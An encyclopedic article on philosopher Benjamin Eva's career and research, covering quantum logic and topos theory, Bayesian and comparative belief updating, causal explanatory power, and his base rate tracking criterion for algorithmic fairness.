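# Benjamin Eva's work in formal epistemology and algorithmic fairness

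## Career from Bristol to Duke

Benjamin Eva is a philosopher at Duke University. He works in formal epistemology, which uses mathematical tools such as probability theory and logic to study knowledge and rational belief. Most of his papers are about how a rational person should form beliefs and revise them as evidence comes in. In 2022 he proposed base rate tracking, a statistical test of whether a predictive algorithm treats different groups of people fairly. Much of other researchers' interest in his work now comes from the debate over that test.

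Formal epistemologists usually represent a degree of belief as a number, called a credence, from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization. Under this rule, a person who learns E should change her credence in H to her old credence in H given E, which is her old credence in "H and E" divided by her old credence in E. For example, a traveller might have credence 0.3 that her train will be late, 0.2 that it is snowing further up the line, and 0.15 that both are true. If she then learns that it is snowing, her credence that the train will be late should rise from 0.3 to 0.15/0.2, or 0.75.

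Predictive algorithms produce risk scores, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that look a lot like credences. A tool for courts, for example, might give a defendant 0.7 as the probability of reoffending. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the predicted property. If 30 out of 100 defendants in a group go on to reoffend, its base rate is 0.3. Eva's test compares the gap between two groups' average risk scores with the gap between their base rates.

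### Bristol and quantum mechanics

Eva earned his MA and PhD at the University of Bristol. According to the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, he finished the doctorate in late 2015 under Richard Pettigrew. Although Pettigrew is a formal epistemologist, Eva's first papers were about quantum mechanics.

In classical physics, the state of a system, such as a ball's position and velocity, determines whether each statement of the form "this quantity has a value in that range" is true or false. But Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that, for all but the simplest quantum systems, it is impossible to label every such statement true or false at once while respecting the mathematical relations among them.

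The logic is odd too, because statements about quantum systems can break the ordinary rule that "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", as Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann pointed out in 1936. If an electron's spin points up along one axis, measuring it along a second axis at right angles to the first can only give up or down, so "up on the first, and either up or down on the second" is true. But no state of the electron makes either "up on the first and up on the second" or "up on the first and down on the second" true.

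One response is to leave the physics alone and change the mathematics around it. Physicists and logicians have tried this in two ways.

Chris Isham proposed topos quantum theory in 1997 and developed it with Jeremy Butterfield and Andreas Döring. (A topos is a mathematical universe with its own logic.) They began from the fact that the trouble arises only among quantities that no experiment can measure together. If a physicist considers only quantities that can be measured together, the system looks classical, and statements about it can be labelled true or false. Each such set of quantities gives a "classical perspective" on the system. Topos quantum theory keeps all the perspectives at once, along with rules for passing from a richer perspective to a poorer one by discarding information. No single overall state fits every perspective, which is the Kochen–Specker theorem in another form.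 The theory replaces plain true and false with richer truth values, which record the perspectives from which a suitably coarsened version of a statement is true. The rule about "and" and "or" then holds again, but "A or not A" no longer has to be fully true.

Quantum set theory goes back to Gaisi Takeuti. In ordinary mathematics an object either belongs to a set or does not. Takeuti built a universe of sets in which membership can take other truth values, drawn from the statements about a quantum system. The real numbers in this universe correspond one to one with the system's physical quantities. He first proved this for the quantities within a single classical perspective, and the result was later extended to all of them. Any statement about a particle's position or momentum then becomes a statement about numbers in the new universe. But the usual rule for combining "and" and "or" fails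 in that larger universe, as it does for statements about quantum systems, so the universe is not a full model of any well-known set theory. Masanao Ozawa showed that large parts of ordinary mathematics still hold in it wherever the quantities concerned are compatible.

The two programmes are clearly similar, but almost nobody had tried to join them. Eva (2015), in *Towards a Paraconsistent Quantum Set Theory*, attempted to recover Takeuti's match between numbers and quantities inside the better-behaved logic of topos quantum theory. He succeeded in one direction, turning every physical quantity whose values stay within fixed limits into a number in the new universe, with different quantities always giving different numbers. Getting from numbers back to quantities was harder. He printed a proof, under the heading "First Attempt At A Proof", that fails at one step because it requires "S or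 not S" to be fully true, which topos quantum theory does not guarantee. A second kind of "not", already in the literature, did not fix the proof, so he introduced a third.

Döring, Eva and Ozawa (2018) then completed the construction in *A Bridge Between Q-Worlds*. Döring worked on the topos approach and Ozawa on the set theory approach. They use "Q-world" for any non-classical mathematical universe of this sort, together with the structures in it that matter for physics. They built a new one from the statements of topos quantum theory and the third "not". They proved that a well-behaved class of its real numbers matches the system's physical quantities one to one, and also matches the real numbers of quantum set theory. They also defined maps that carry ideas and results from one programme to the other.

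The logic that makes this possible is paraconsistent, meaning that a contradiction does not entail every other statement. In the new Q-world, "S and not S" is completely false only when S is completely true or completely false. Döring and colleagues had not expected to connect the two programmes through this kind of logic, and they called the paper a first step towards a single framework. The paper shows how the mathematics of the two programmes fits together, but it gives physicists no reason to prefer either programme's picture of the world.

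Eva had already doubted one of those pictures. Isham and Döring promoted topos quantum theory as a more realist version of quantum mechanics, one that describes how things are as well as predicting measurements. They listed three marks of a realist theory: talk of a system's properties makes sense, statements about the system obey classical logic, and there is a space of states, each of which determines whether every statement is true or false. In *Topos Theoretic Quantum Realism*, a paper he posted in 2016, Eva tested the theory against these criteria. It meets the first if one accepts a thin notion of a property, but fails the second outright. On the third, the theory provides a new space of states but no new states, so its users must use those of the old formalism.

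He added his own objection that the theory's set of "physical propositions" is far larger than the set of claims physicists make about the values of quantities, and that most of the extra ones, which he called "phantom propositions", have no evident physical meaning. But he thought the theory's truth values were much better motivated than the catch-all "indeterminate" that Hans Reichenbach had suggested for awkward quantum statements. He concluded that realism comes in degrees, and that asking whether this theory is simply realist or not doesn't help much.

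That paper has little to do with algorithms, but Eva's later papers on fairness use much the same method. He takes the conditions that people say a theory should meet, states them exactly, and checks mathematically which of them a theory can satisfy.

### Munich and Konstanz

In 2016 Eva moved to Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) for a one-year postdoctoral post at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy and the Center for Advanced Studies. His subject changed at about this time. PhilSci Archive's *Items where Author is "Eva, Benjamin"* lists 17 preprints from 2016 to 2023. Only two concern quantum mechanics, and nearly all the others are about rational belief and causation. Eight have Stephan Hartmann, a philosopher at LMU, as a co-author, and the first of those date from 2017.

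Eva next went to the University of Konstanz, in southern Germany, on a fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation. The foundation lists his start date as 1 September 2017 and his host as the Konstanz philosopher Thomas Müller. Its profile of Eva lists the keywords causation, topos theory, determinism, branching spacetimes and general relativity. These are mostly topics in philosophy of physics, so he had evidently not dropped the old subject when he took up the new one.

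He stayed in Konstanz when his Humboldt funding ended, becoming a Research Fellow of the Zukunftskolleg in April 2019. The Zukunftskolleg is the university's institute for researchers who have a doctorate but not yet a professorship. Its *Newsletter Issue 03/2020* (2020) confirms the year he started, and the institute's *former fellows* page gives August 2020 as his departure date. He served less than a third of the five-year fellowship.

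### The project on theory formation

Eva described his plans in the Zukunftskolleg's *Annual Report 2018*. He said that science needs both theory formation, in which scientists invent concepts and theories, and theory choice, in which they test the theories and pick the best. Work on scientific method had dealt almost exclusively with theory choice. Eva wanted to know whether there are also general strategies for theory formation, rules that a rational inquirer should follow to come up with fruitful new concepts.

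He meant to draw on cognitive science, the history and philosophy of science, and research on artificial intelligence. When he arrived, he told the Zukunftskolleg that the project would also aim to produce "new computational models of theory formation in artificial intelligence agents". In a later summary of his aims, the institute went further and described automating some of the most creative parts of science. Eva was therefore working with learning machines three years before the fairness paper, though on a very different question.

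Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019) published one such model in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, which places a simple learning program in a toy laboratory. The co-authors included Müller and the physicist Hans Briegel, who had helped to invent the type of program they used. The laboratory contains 27 objects, one for each combination of three possible masses, three sizes and three electric charges. There are six experiments, two for each property. For example, the results of hanging an object from a spring and of hitting it with a fixed force both depend on its mass, while the result of passing it near a compass depends on its charge.

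The program is given none of this information. In each round, it receives an object identified only by a whole number from 1 to 27, picks an experiment, and predicts the outcome. A correct prediction earns a reward. Each experiment has three possible outcomes, so blind guessing succeeds a third of the time. The program has five million rounds to improve on that rate.

A program could succeed by rote, since there are only 162 pairs of object and experiment to memorise. To get beyond rote learning, Ried and colleagues modified the program's internal structure so that something like the concepts of mass, size and charge could form, and they specified how an outside observer could find those concepts by inspecting the structure. The advantage over rote learning appears when the program is given an unfamiliar object. If it has found that one hidden property governs both the spring and the impact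 experiments, it can use the object's response to an impact to predict what the spring will do. The programs in which an observer could identify such concepts were noticeably better at applying old knowledge to new experiences.

This captures some of theory formation, since the labels carry no information and the program has to find how to group the experiments and objects. But the designers made the task easier than real inquiry. They supplied a complete list of experiments and possible outcomes, whereas a working scientist usually has to think up the experiments too. They also let each experiment depend on exactly one property and removed all chance from the results. Ried and colleagues described the absence of chance as a simplification they meant to relax in later work.

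They also became more careful about the philosophy. The 2019 version opens with the view, which they call mainstream, that having abstract concepts is both necessary and sufficient for genuine thought. In the version published in *Minds and Machines* in January 2023, they call such concepts only "amongst the most characteristic indicators" of genuine thought. This claim is much easier to defend, and readers can accept it and admire the program without granting that it thinks.

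The general strategies Eva had hoped to find have not appeared, at least in journals. Duke University's *Scholarly Works* page for him lists no other article on theory formation.

### Duke

Eva joined Duke's philosophy department in autumn 2020. Duke's records list him as assistant research professor from 2020 to 2022, and they are more reliable than the Konstanz newsletter, which announced the job as an assistant professorship. He became assistant professor in 2022, the year *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published his paper on base rate tracking, and associate professor in 2024. He still held that post in August 2026.

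The Munich center had listed his interests as epistemology, metaphysics, logic and the philosophy of science, "especially physics". His page at Duke University omits physics and adds decision theory, causal inference and AI ethics. Reuben Stern, who began writing papers on causation with Eva in 2017, now works in the same department, and in 2024 the university gave Eva a seed grant for a Duke Causation Group.

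## Work on rational belief and causation, 2017 to 2024

Conditionalization covers learning a plain fact, such as that it is snowing. But people also learn conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if A, then B", and philosophers disagree about whether these state facts. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) asked how a rational person should change her credences when she learns a conditional from a completely reliable source.

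### Learning that "if A, then B"

Suppose a person thinks the four combinations of true and false for two claims, A and B, are equally likely. She then learns that if A is true, B is certain to be true. This rules out A without B. If she conditionalizes on "not A, or B", the other three combinations get 1/3 each. Her credence in B rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which seems right, but her credence in A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because A is true in only one of the three. Karl Popper and David Miller pointed out this effect in 1983, and many philosophers have found it absurd, because learning what would happen if it rained does not seem like a reason to think rain less likely.

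Eva and colleagues defended the drop in the person's confidence in A. She has learned that one way for A to be true is impossible, and she has learned nothing against any of the ways for A to be false. They thought the supposed counterexamples leave out part of what she learns.

In one of these, from Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn, Sarah and her sister plan to have drinks at a hotel at sunset. Sarah thinks they can sit inside if it rains. Her sister, who has checked with the hotel, tells her that if it rains they can't have their drinks there. Sarah surely shouldn't become less confident that it will rain, but conditionalizing on the bare conditional makes her less confident. Eva and colleagues replied that Sarah also learns that something, perhaps a wedding party, will keep them from sitting inside. Neither the obstacle nor the rain causes the other, so she should treat them as independent.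 Once she conditionalizes on the obstacle, the conditional follows from what she already knows, and her credence in rain doesn't change. Causal structure therefore affects which propositions Sarah should include when she updates, but not the updating rule.

Most everyday conditionals are weaker than this. "If you smoke, you'll get lung cancer" doesn't mean that every smoker gets it. The standard test case for weaker conditionals is Bas van Fraassen's 1981 puzzle about Judy Benjamin, a soldier who has landed in one of four equal quadrants, two in Red territory and two in Blue. In each territory, one quadrant belongs to Second Company and the other to headquarters. Judy gives each quadrant a credence of 1/4. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in Second Company's area. This doesn't rule out any quadrant, so she has nothing to conditionalize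 on.

The usual answer is that Judy should adopt the nearest probability distribution that fits the message, so that she changes her mind no more than she has to. A popular measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of Q × log(Q/P) over all the possibilities, where P is the old credence in each and Q the new one. Minimizing it lowers Judy's credence that she is in Red territory from 0.5 to about 0.467, although the message seems to contain no information about that. The inverse Kullback–Leibler divergence swaps the two distributions and sums P × log(P/Q). Minimizing it keeps her credence in Red at exactly 0.5, split into 3/8 for Second Company and 1/8 for headquarters.

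Eva and colleagues did not want to pick a measure just because it gives the popular answer about Judy. Infinitely many measures, called f-divergences, agree with standard Bayesian updating whenever a person learns a new probability for a single proposition, but they generally disagree about Judy. So Eva and colleagues also required the new credences to have the highest expected accuracy, calculated from the old credences. They allowed any "strictly proper" score for inaccuracy, meaning one on which people always expect their own credences to do best. By a theorem from statistics, the inverse Kullback–Leibler divergence is the only f-divergence that fits such a score. The matching score penalizes a person by minus the logarithm of her credence in whatever turns out to be true. Some philosophers reject this score, but Eva and colleagues took their result as evidence in its favour.

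Minimizing this divergence never changes the credence in A when the conditional is weak, but sometimes that credence should change. Eva and his coauthors give the example of Lena, a scientist who learns that one of her hypotheses (A) makes a certain experimental result (B) likely. She should become more confident in the hypothesis if she already expects that result, and less confident if she expects the opposite. They therefore added a step before the minimization, which requires the credence in A to rise if the old credence in B was above 1/2, fall if it was below 1/2, and otherwise stay the same. They also offered a version in which the credence in A stays the same for a wider range of middle values of the old credence in B.

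Günther and Trpin (2022) attacked this extra step in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*. Suppose you doubt that tomorrow's match will be cancelled, and you learn that it probably will be cancelled if it rains. Under the rule, you must become less confident that it will rain. Günther and Trpin objected that rain causes cancellations, not the reverse, so on a causal reading of the sentence your confidence in rain shouldn't change. They also complained that Eva and colleagues had designed the rule around Lena and then cited Lena in its support.

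Günther and Trpin add that the rule doesn't specify how much the credence in A should change. In fact, when the rule requires a change, there is no nearest distribution to adopt. The divergence is smallest when the credence in A stays the same, so for any rise or fall, a smaller one would bring the person nearer to her old credences.

None of this affects the accuracy argument for the inverse divergence. The difficulty is deciding what to infer about A from a conditional, which depends on how A and B are connected, and a person's credence in B is a poor guide to that connection. Eva and colleagues accepted that one could drop the extra step, but doing so would mean giving up the intuitive verdicts about Lena.

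In *The Logic of Conditional Belief*, Eva (2020) examined which inferences involving "if" are valid. He combined two norms. On the Lockean theory, a person believes whatever she has a high enough credence in. On the Ramsey test, she believes "if A, then B" when she would believe B on the supposition that A. Eva argued that together these norms support the logic of Robert Stalnaker, who had turned the Ramsey test into a truth condition on which "if A, then B" is true when B holds in the possible world most like ours in which A holds. Eva argued that Stalnaker did, in a real sense, capture Ramsey's conditional, contrary to the usual history. Philosophers who reject the Lockean theory can resist the argument.

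### Having no evidence

Conditionalization also requires initial credences. Under the best-known proposal for setting them, the principle of indifference, a person with no relevant evidence should spread her credence equally over the possibilities. But the result depends on how she describes those possibilities. Suppose she knows only that a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 feet. If she spreads her credence equally over side lengths, the probability that a cube's sides are at most 1 foot is 1/2. If she spreads it equally over face areas, which can be up to 4 square feet, that probability is 1/4. If she uses volumes, it is 1/8.

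In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva tried to state the principle of indifference without numerical degrees of belief. He used comparative confidence instead, meaning judgments that one proposition is at least as likely as another. The principle has two natural versions in these terms.

The obvious rule is that a person without evidence should be equally confident in every possibility. John Norton had already noticed that this rule gives consistent advice, but Eva showed that the advice is bad. In the cube case, a person who follows it must be as confident that the area is between 1 and 2 square feet as that it is between 1 and 4. Suppose she has a ticket that pays a million dollars if the area is between 1 and 2. She wouldn't pay a cent to swap it for one that pays the same amount if the area is between 1 and 4, even though the new ticket wins whenever the old one does and also wins if the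 area is between 2 and 4.

Eva preferred the other restatement, on which a person without evidence doesn't compare the possibilities at all. This avoids the problem because the absence of a comparison, unlike equal confidence, isn't transitive. The person can have no view on whether the side is longer or shorter than 1 foot and still be more confident in the wide range of areas than in the narrow one.

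He also proved that this version settles what a completely ignorant person should think. She should be at least as confident in q as in p only when p logically entails q. The proof assumes only very weak conditions, chiefly that anyone at least as confident in q as in p should be at least as confident in "not p" as in "not q". Suppose she is at least as confident in q as in p, although p could be true without q. She must then be at least as confident in "not p" as in "not q". Since "p without q" entails "not q", she must also be at least as confident in "not p" as in "p without q". But "not p" and "p without q" are rival possibilities about which she has no evidence, so she shouldn't be comparing them.

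Eva uses an example from Susanna Rinard to show that a person who starts from logic alone can still learn from evidence. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or only a tenth are, and someone draws a green one. This should favour the all-green urn. Some philosophers represent ignorance as an imprecise credence, a range from 0 to 1, and Rinard showed that on their account this range never changes, however many green marbles are drawn. Eva's agent also starts with no view about which urn it is, but she judges in advance that "all green, and the draw is green" is more likely than "a tenth green, and the draw is green". When she sees the green marble, she comes to favour the all-green urn.

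Defenders of imprecise credences may reply that the learning comes entirely from this advance judgment. Eva anticipated this reply and argued in the preprint that their range would not change even if they adopted the same judgment. This is mistaken. If x is the credence in the all-green urn, the judgment requires x to be greater than (1 − x)/10, so x must be greater than 1/11. The range therefore can't start near 0, and drawing one green marble raises its lower end from 1/11 to 1/2. An agent with imprecise credences can thus learn from the draw too. Eva's account keeps a smaller advantage, because his agent still counts as having no view between the urns when she makes the judgment, whereas a range that starts at 1/11 no longer represents complete ignorance.

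### Learning without numbers

In the urn case, Eva assumed a rule for revising comparative judgments, which he later defended in *Comparative Learning* (Eva 2023). Under this rule, which he calls comparative conditionalization, a person who learns E should be at least as confident in Q as in P exactly when she was already at least as confident in "E and Q" as in "E and P". For example, someone in a windowless room thinks rain with thunder more likely than sunshine with thunder. If he then hears that it is thundering, he should think rain more likely than sunshine.

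Anyone who has credences and conditionalizes automatically obeys comparative conditionalization. Eva wanted an argument for the rule that also worked for people without credences, and he based it on relevance. Suppose you think Alice is more likely to be in Falmouth than in Redruth, and you learn only that she is in Cornwall. Both towns are in Cornwall, so you have learned nothing about which of them she is in, and you should keep your old judgment. Eva proved that, given three weak conditions on rational judgments, comparative conditionalization is the only rule that always respects this principle.

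He considered this argument stronger than its counterpart for ordinary conditionalization, because there is more than one way to treat the remaining possibilities impartially when credences are numerical. If three possibilities have credences 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and the first is ruled out, conditionalization keeps the ratio between the other two and gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Adding the same amount to each instead gives 7/12 and 5/12. Both methods keep the two possibilities in the same order, so the comparative principle can't be used to choose between them.

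With more possibilities, though, equal additions can violate the comparative principle. If the credences are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and the first possibility is ruled out, equal additions raise the others to roughly 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. The last two together were less likely than the second and are now more likely, which the principle forbids. So the principle gives ordinary conditionalization more support than Eva suggested. He and his co-authors had already rejected equal additions in the paper on conditionals, citing a case of Benjamin Levinstein's in which the method leaves a firm sceptic undecided about ghosts after a glimpse of a car's colour.

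Eva acknowledged that the rule applies only when a person becomes certain of something. It does not cover someone who learns merely that one proposition is more likely than another, and there is not yet a comparative equivalent of moving to the nearest probability distribution.

### Losing an opinion

*Comparative Opinion Loss*, by Eva and Stern, studies a case from Roger White in which a person learns more but ends up with fewer opinions. The case involves two coins. One is fair and has heads and tails. The other has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias. You should be equally confident in heads and tails, but if Eva is right about indifference, you should make no comparison between black and grey.

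Someone now tosses both coins out of your sight and promises to tell you either that the first landed heads if and only if the second landed black, or that the first landed heads if and only if the second landed grey, whichever is true. Suppose you hear the message about black. Under comparative conditionalization, you can stay equally confident in heads and tails only if you were already equally confident in "heads and black" and "tails and grey". Adding "heads and grey" to both sides shows that you must have been equally confident in heads and grey. Adding "tails and black" instead shows that you must have been equally confident in black and tails. Since you thought heads and tails equally likely, you must have thought the same of black and grey. But you had no view about black and grey, so you have to give up your opinion about heads and tails. The message about grey would have had the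 same effect, so you know before hearing either message that you will lose your opinion about a coin you know to be fair.

Philosophers already knew that imprecise credences behave like this, and some, including White, took it as a reason to reject them. Eva and Stern showed that the problem also arises for people who have no credences of any kind. The adding step rests on an assumption, but dropping it doesn't help, because the person can then lose her opinion about the fair coin just by learning how the other coin landed.

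Eva and Stern found three ways out worth taking seriously. You could ignore what you know about the fair coin's chances. You could compare black and grey without any evidence, which means abandoning Eva's own indifference principle. Or you could deny that you should adopt today the attitude you know you will rationally have tomorrow. They endorsed none of these, but noted that only the last guarantees that you treat the two coins differently. They suggested a mild form of it, on which you should defer to your future self's judgments but not to her lack of them, since a lack of judgment gives you nothing to defer to. They admitted the difficulty that she lacks a judgment precisely because she has more evidence than you do.

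### Causes and explanations

The learning programs in Eva's toy laboratory had to infer which hidden properties caused what they observed. In their work on explanation, Eva and Stern take the causal structure as given and examine how well one event explains another.

Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed in 2011 that a good explanation makes the thing it explains less surprising. They measured the power of C to explain E as the difference between P(C given E) and P(C given not E), divided by their sum. The result is positive when C makes E more likely and zero when C doesn't change E's probability. Eva and Stern (2017), in *Causal Explanatory Power*, accepted the basic idea but argued that probabilities alone aren't enough to measure explanatory power.

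One problem is that people usually ask for an explanation of something they already know happened. If you know that the weather vane broke, your credence that it broke is 1, and nothing can raise it. Eva and Stern therefore replaced a person's actual credences with those she judges appropriate when she considers only the causal system. In their example, a tornado has probability 0.05, and the vane breaks with probability 0.75 in a tornado and 0.005 otherwise. With these probabilities, Schupbach and Sprenger's measure gives the tornado a score of about 0.97 out of 1, whether or not anyone has seen the broken vane.

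How much a cause explains can also depend on background knowledge. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause it too, so the two effects could cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the women who don't take the pill become pregnant and none of the women who take it do. Thrombosis affects 3 in 1,000 pregnant women, 2 in 1,000 women on the pill and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The overall risk is then 2 in 1,000 with or without the pill, so the pill's explanatory power is zero. But if we know that Suzy, who has thrombosis, was never pregnant, we should compare 2 in 1,000 with 1 in 1,000, and her taking the pill does help to explain her illness.

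Conditionalizing on whatever else we know doesn't solve this problem in general, because it goes wrong in other causal systems. If the lawn is wet, learning that it didn't rain makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on, even though the dry weather didn't turn the sprinkler on. We need to know what causes what to tell the cases apart.

Eva and Stern's solution relies on interventions, in which someone sets a cause from outside instead of observing it. As David Kinney summarizes their measure in *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, a cause explains an event well, other things being equal, if learning that an intervention had produced the cause would have let us predict the event. Learning that someone had forced the weather to be dry would not help us predict whether the sprinkler was on, so the dry weather does not explain the sprinkler's state on this measure.

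The measure can be no better than the causal hypothesis behind it. Eva and Stern accepted this, and thought it reasonable in some contexts to assess an explanation relative to what a textbook says, even if the textbook is wrong. The measure also doesn't account for whether an explanation gives the full causal history of an event. Kinney points out that philosophers often value this as well as making the event predictable, and he proved that a single family of measures satisfies both demands.

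## The 2022 proposal: base rate tracking

Eva published *Algorithmic Fairness and Base Rate Tracking* six years into a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. COMPAS scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The score depends partly on a questionnaire that covers topics such as prior arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race.

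### The dispute over COMPAS

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Will Fleisher calls COMPAS an important motivating case for research on fair algorithms. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. The overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but COMPAS made different kinds of mistakes. Among people with no later arrest, it had labelled black defendants high risk much more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, denied that the tool was biased. Other researchers pointed out that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whether they were black or white.

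The two sides were using different tests of fairness. Risk scores are calibrated if, within every group, a share p of the people with score p have the predicted property. For example, 70% of black defendants with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and so do 70% of white defendants with that score. Weak calibration, also called predictive equity, requires only that people with the same score have the property at the same rate in every group. If 20% of the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend in both groups, that score meets the requirement for weak calibration but not for full calibration. ProPublica's complaint is closer to equalized odds, which requires the average score to be the same in every group among people who have the property, and also among people who lack it. COMPAS satisfies weak calibration but violates equalized odds, according to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a later study that also applies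 Eva's test to the tool.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that an algorithm cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds unless the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) later illustrated the conflict with two groups of three people. In one group, two people have the property and everyone scores 2/3. In the other, one person has it and everyone scores 1/3. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but people who lack the property score 2/3 in one group and 1/3 in the other, which violates equalized odds.

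Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, concluded that most of the proposed tests are not requirements of fairness. Suppose everyone gets a coin at random, labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into room A or room B. An algorithm predicts heads by using each person's label as their score. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to the people in either room. Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, 10 people in each room get heads. The average score of those 10 people is 0.6875 in room A and 0.52 in room B, so a fair algorithm violates equalized odds even though the base rates are equal.

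Hedden considered eleven criteria, and his algorithm could violate all of them except calibration. He did not insist that calibration is necessary for fairness, but he found it intuitively compelling, because without it the same score would be different evidence about people from different groups. He added in a footnote that this reasoning may support only weak calibration, and that the rest of calibration may be a matter of accuracy. Eva argued that weak calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

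### Young and old drivers

Lily Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, reproduces the example Eva used to show that weak calibration is not necessary. An algorithm scores drivers for risk and looks only at their credit. Drivers with good credit get 1/20 and drivers with bad credit get 1/10. Eva divides the drivers into four groups of equal size. With 80 drivers in each group, and accidents as the outcome, his figures come to this:

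| Group | Base rate | Risk score | Accidents | Accidents implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3/80 | 1/20 | 3 | 4 |
| Young, bad credit | 3/80 | 1/10 | 3 | 8 |
| Old, good credit | 1/40 | 1/20 | 2 | 4 |
| Old, bad credit | 1/20 | 1/10 | 4 | 8 |

Weak calibration fails at both scores. Among drivers who score 1/20, old drivers have fewer accidents than young drivers, so the algorithm is too harsh on the old. Among those who score 1/10, old drivers have more accidents, so it is too lenient with them. The two errors cancel out, since each age group has 6 accidents and the scores imply 12 for each. Eva concluded that the algorithm does not systematically favour either age group and is fair to both.

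A defender of weak calibration could reply that the algorithm is unfair to old drivers with good credit. Eva accepted that they do worse than young drivers with good credit, but he questioned whether fairness requires a statistical test to hold for such narrow groups. If it had to hold for every possible group, only a perfect predictor could pass. As Hu explains, one can always group together the people an algorithm got wrong, and the scores won't be calibrated for that group. Eva thought it more reasonable to decide in advance which groups are significant because of their "important social, political, economic and historical origins and ramifications". On this view, the old and the young may count as significant groups even if old drivers with good credit do not.

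### Redlining

Eva also argued that weak calibration is too easy to satisfy. His example was based on redlining, the practice of using people's neighbourhoods as a proxy for their race to deny them loans. He imagined a bank that scores applicants' risk of default purely by postal code. Black and white applicants from the same postal code default at similar rates, so the scores are weakly calibrated. But black applicants live mostly in the poorer areas, where the scores are worse.

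Suppose, for example, that the bank gives a score of 0.8 to everyone from Northside and 0.2 to everyone from Southside, but 50% of Northside applicants and 40% of Southside applicants default, whatever their race. If 90% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants live in Northside, the average score is 0.74 for black applicants and 0.26 for white applicants. Their base rates are 0.49 and 0.41. The average scores differ by 48 percentage points and the base rates by only 8, yet the scores don't violate weak calibration.

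Eva thought there was something unfair in the predictions themselves, and that a statistical test should be able to detect it without any information about how the algorithm works. He conceded that the use of postal codes might also explain the unfairness, since race, address and default are linked through a history of injustice.

Full calibration detects it too, because far fewer than 80% of Northside applicants default. Stewart and colleagues later proved that calibrated scores always satisfy base rate tracking, so no example of this kind can count against full calibration.

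Both tests also miss one kind of redlining. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel pointed out that a bank could limit loans to minority applicants by estimating risk from neighbourhood alone and ignoring income and credit history. Suppose the bank corrects its scores to 0.5 for Northside and 0.4 for Southside. The scores are now calibrated and satisfy base rate tracking, but a well-paid black applicant from Northside still gets the same score as her riskiest neighbour. Base rate tracking therefore detects redlining when the scores exaggerate the difference between the groups, but not when the bank merely ignores information about individuals.

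### The criterion

Base rate tracking holds when the difference between two groups' average risk scores equals the difference between their base rates. If S stands for a group's average score and R for its base rate, then for groups A and B:

S(A) − S(B) = R(A) − R(B)

This is the same as requiring S(A) − R(A) = S(B) − R(B). An algorithm may overestimate or underestimate risk, as long as it does so by the same amount and in the same direction for both groups. The drivers' scores are on average twice what they should be, but they pass because the excess is 3/80 for both the young and the old. Strictly speaking, Eva's definition uses expected base rates, so that a fair algorithm doesn't become unfair through bad luck.

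Eva's rationale is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups needs a corresponding difference between the groups to justify it. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) splits the criterion in two. The gap in scores must be no larger than the gap in base rates, so that similar groups get similar treatment, and it must also be no smaller. If women reoffend much less often than men, for example, a tool that predicts similar rates for both is unfair to women.

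The same rationale fits ratio base rate tracking, which requires S(A)/S(B) to equal R(A)/R(B). Hedden had mentioned a similar condition in a footnote without arguing for it. Scores can satisfy one version of the criterion and violate the other. If the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3 and the average scores are 5/6 and 1/2, both differences are 1/3, so base rate tracking holds. But the scores are in the ratio 5 to 3 and the base rates are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the ratio version fails. Eva left the choice between the two versions open.

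Eva proposed base rate tracking only as a necessary condition for fairness, and it isn't sufficient. A bank that scored each applicant by the default rate for their race would pass. So would an otherwise fair and accurate algorithm that swapped the scores of a well-qualified and a badly qualified applicant from the same group, because the group's average score would stay the same. Eva expects that other statistical tests will also be needed, and he thinks no statistical test will detect some kinds of unfairness, such as malicious intent.

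He also separates the fairness of predictions from the fairness of decisions based on them and of the process that produced the data. If past discrimination has raised a group's base rate, one can accept the group's higher scores as fair predictions and still argue that its members deserve preferential treatment when the bank decides who gets a loan.

### Counterexamples

Rush Stewart (2024) points out in *The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* that Hedden's coins are not a counterexample to base rate tracking, because scores taken from the coins' labels are calibrated. In the example above, both rooms have an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 0.5.

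In one of the more troublesome examples, Fleisher imagines a city deciding which houses to treat for lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes. Missing a case could poison a child, and treatment is cheap, so the city's algorithm gives every house the maximum score of 10. The groups' average scores are equal despite their different base rates, so the algorithm violates base rate tracking, even though nobody has any reason to complain.

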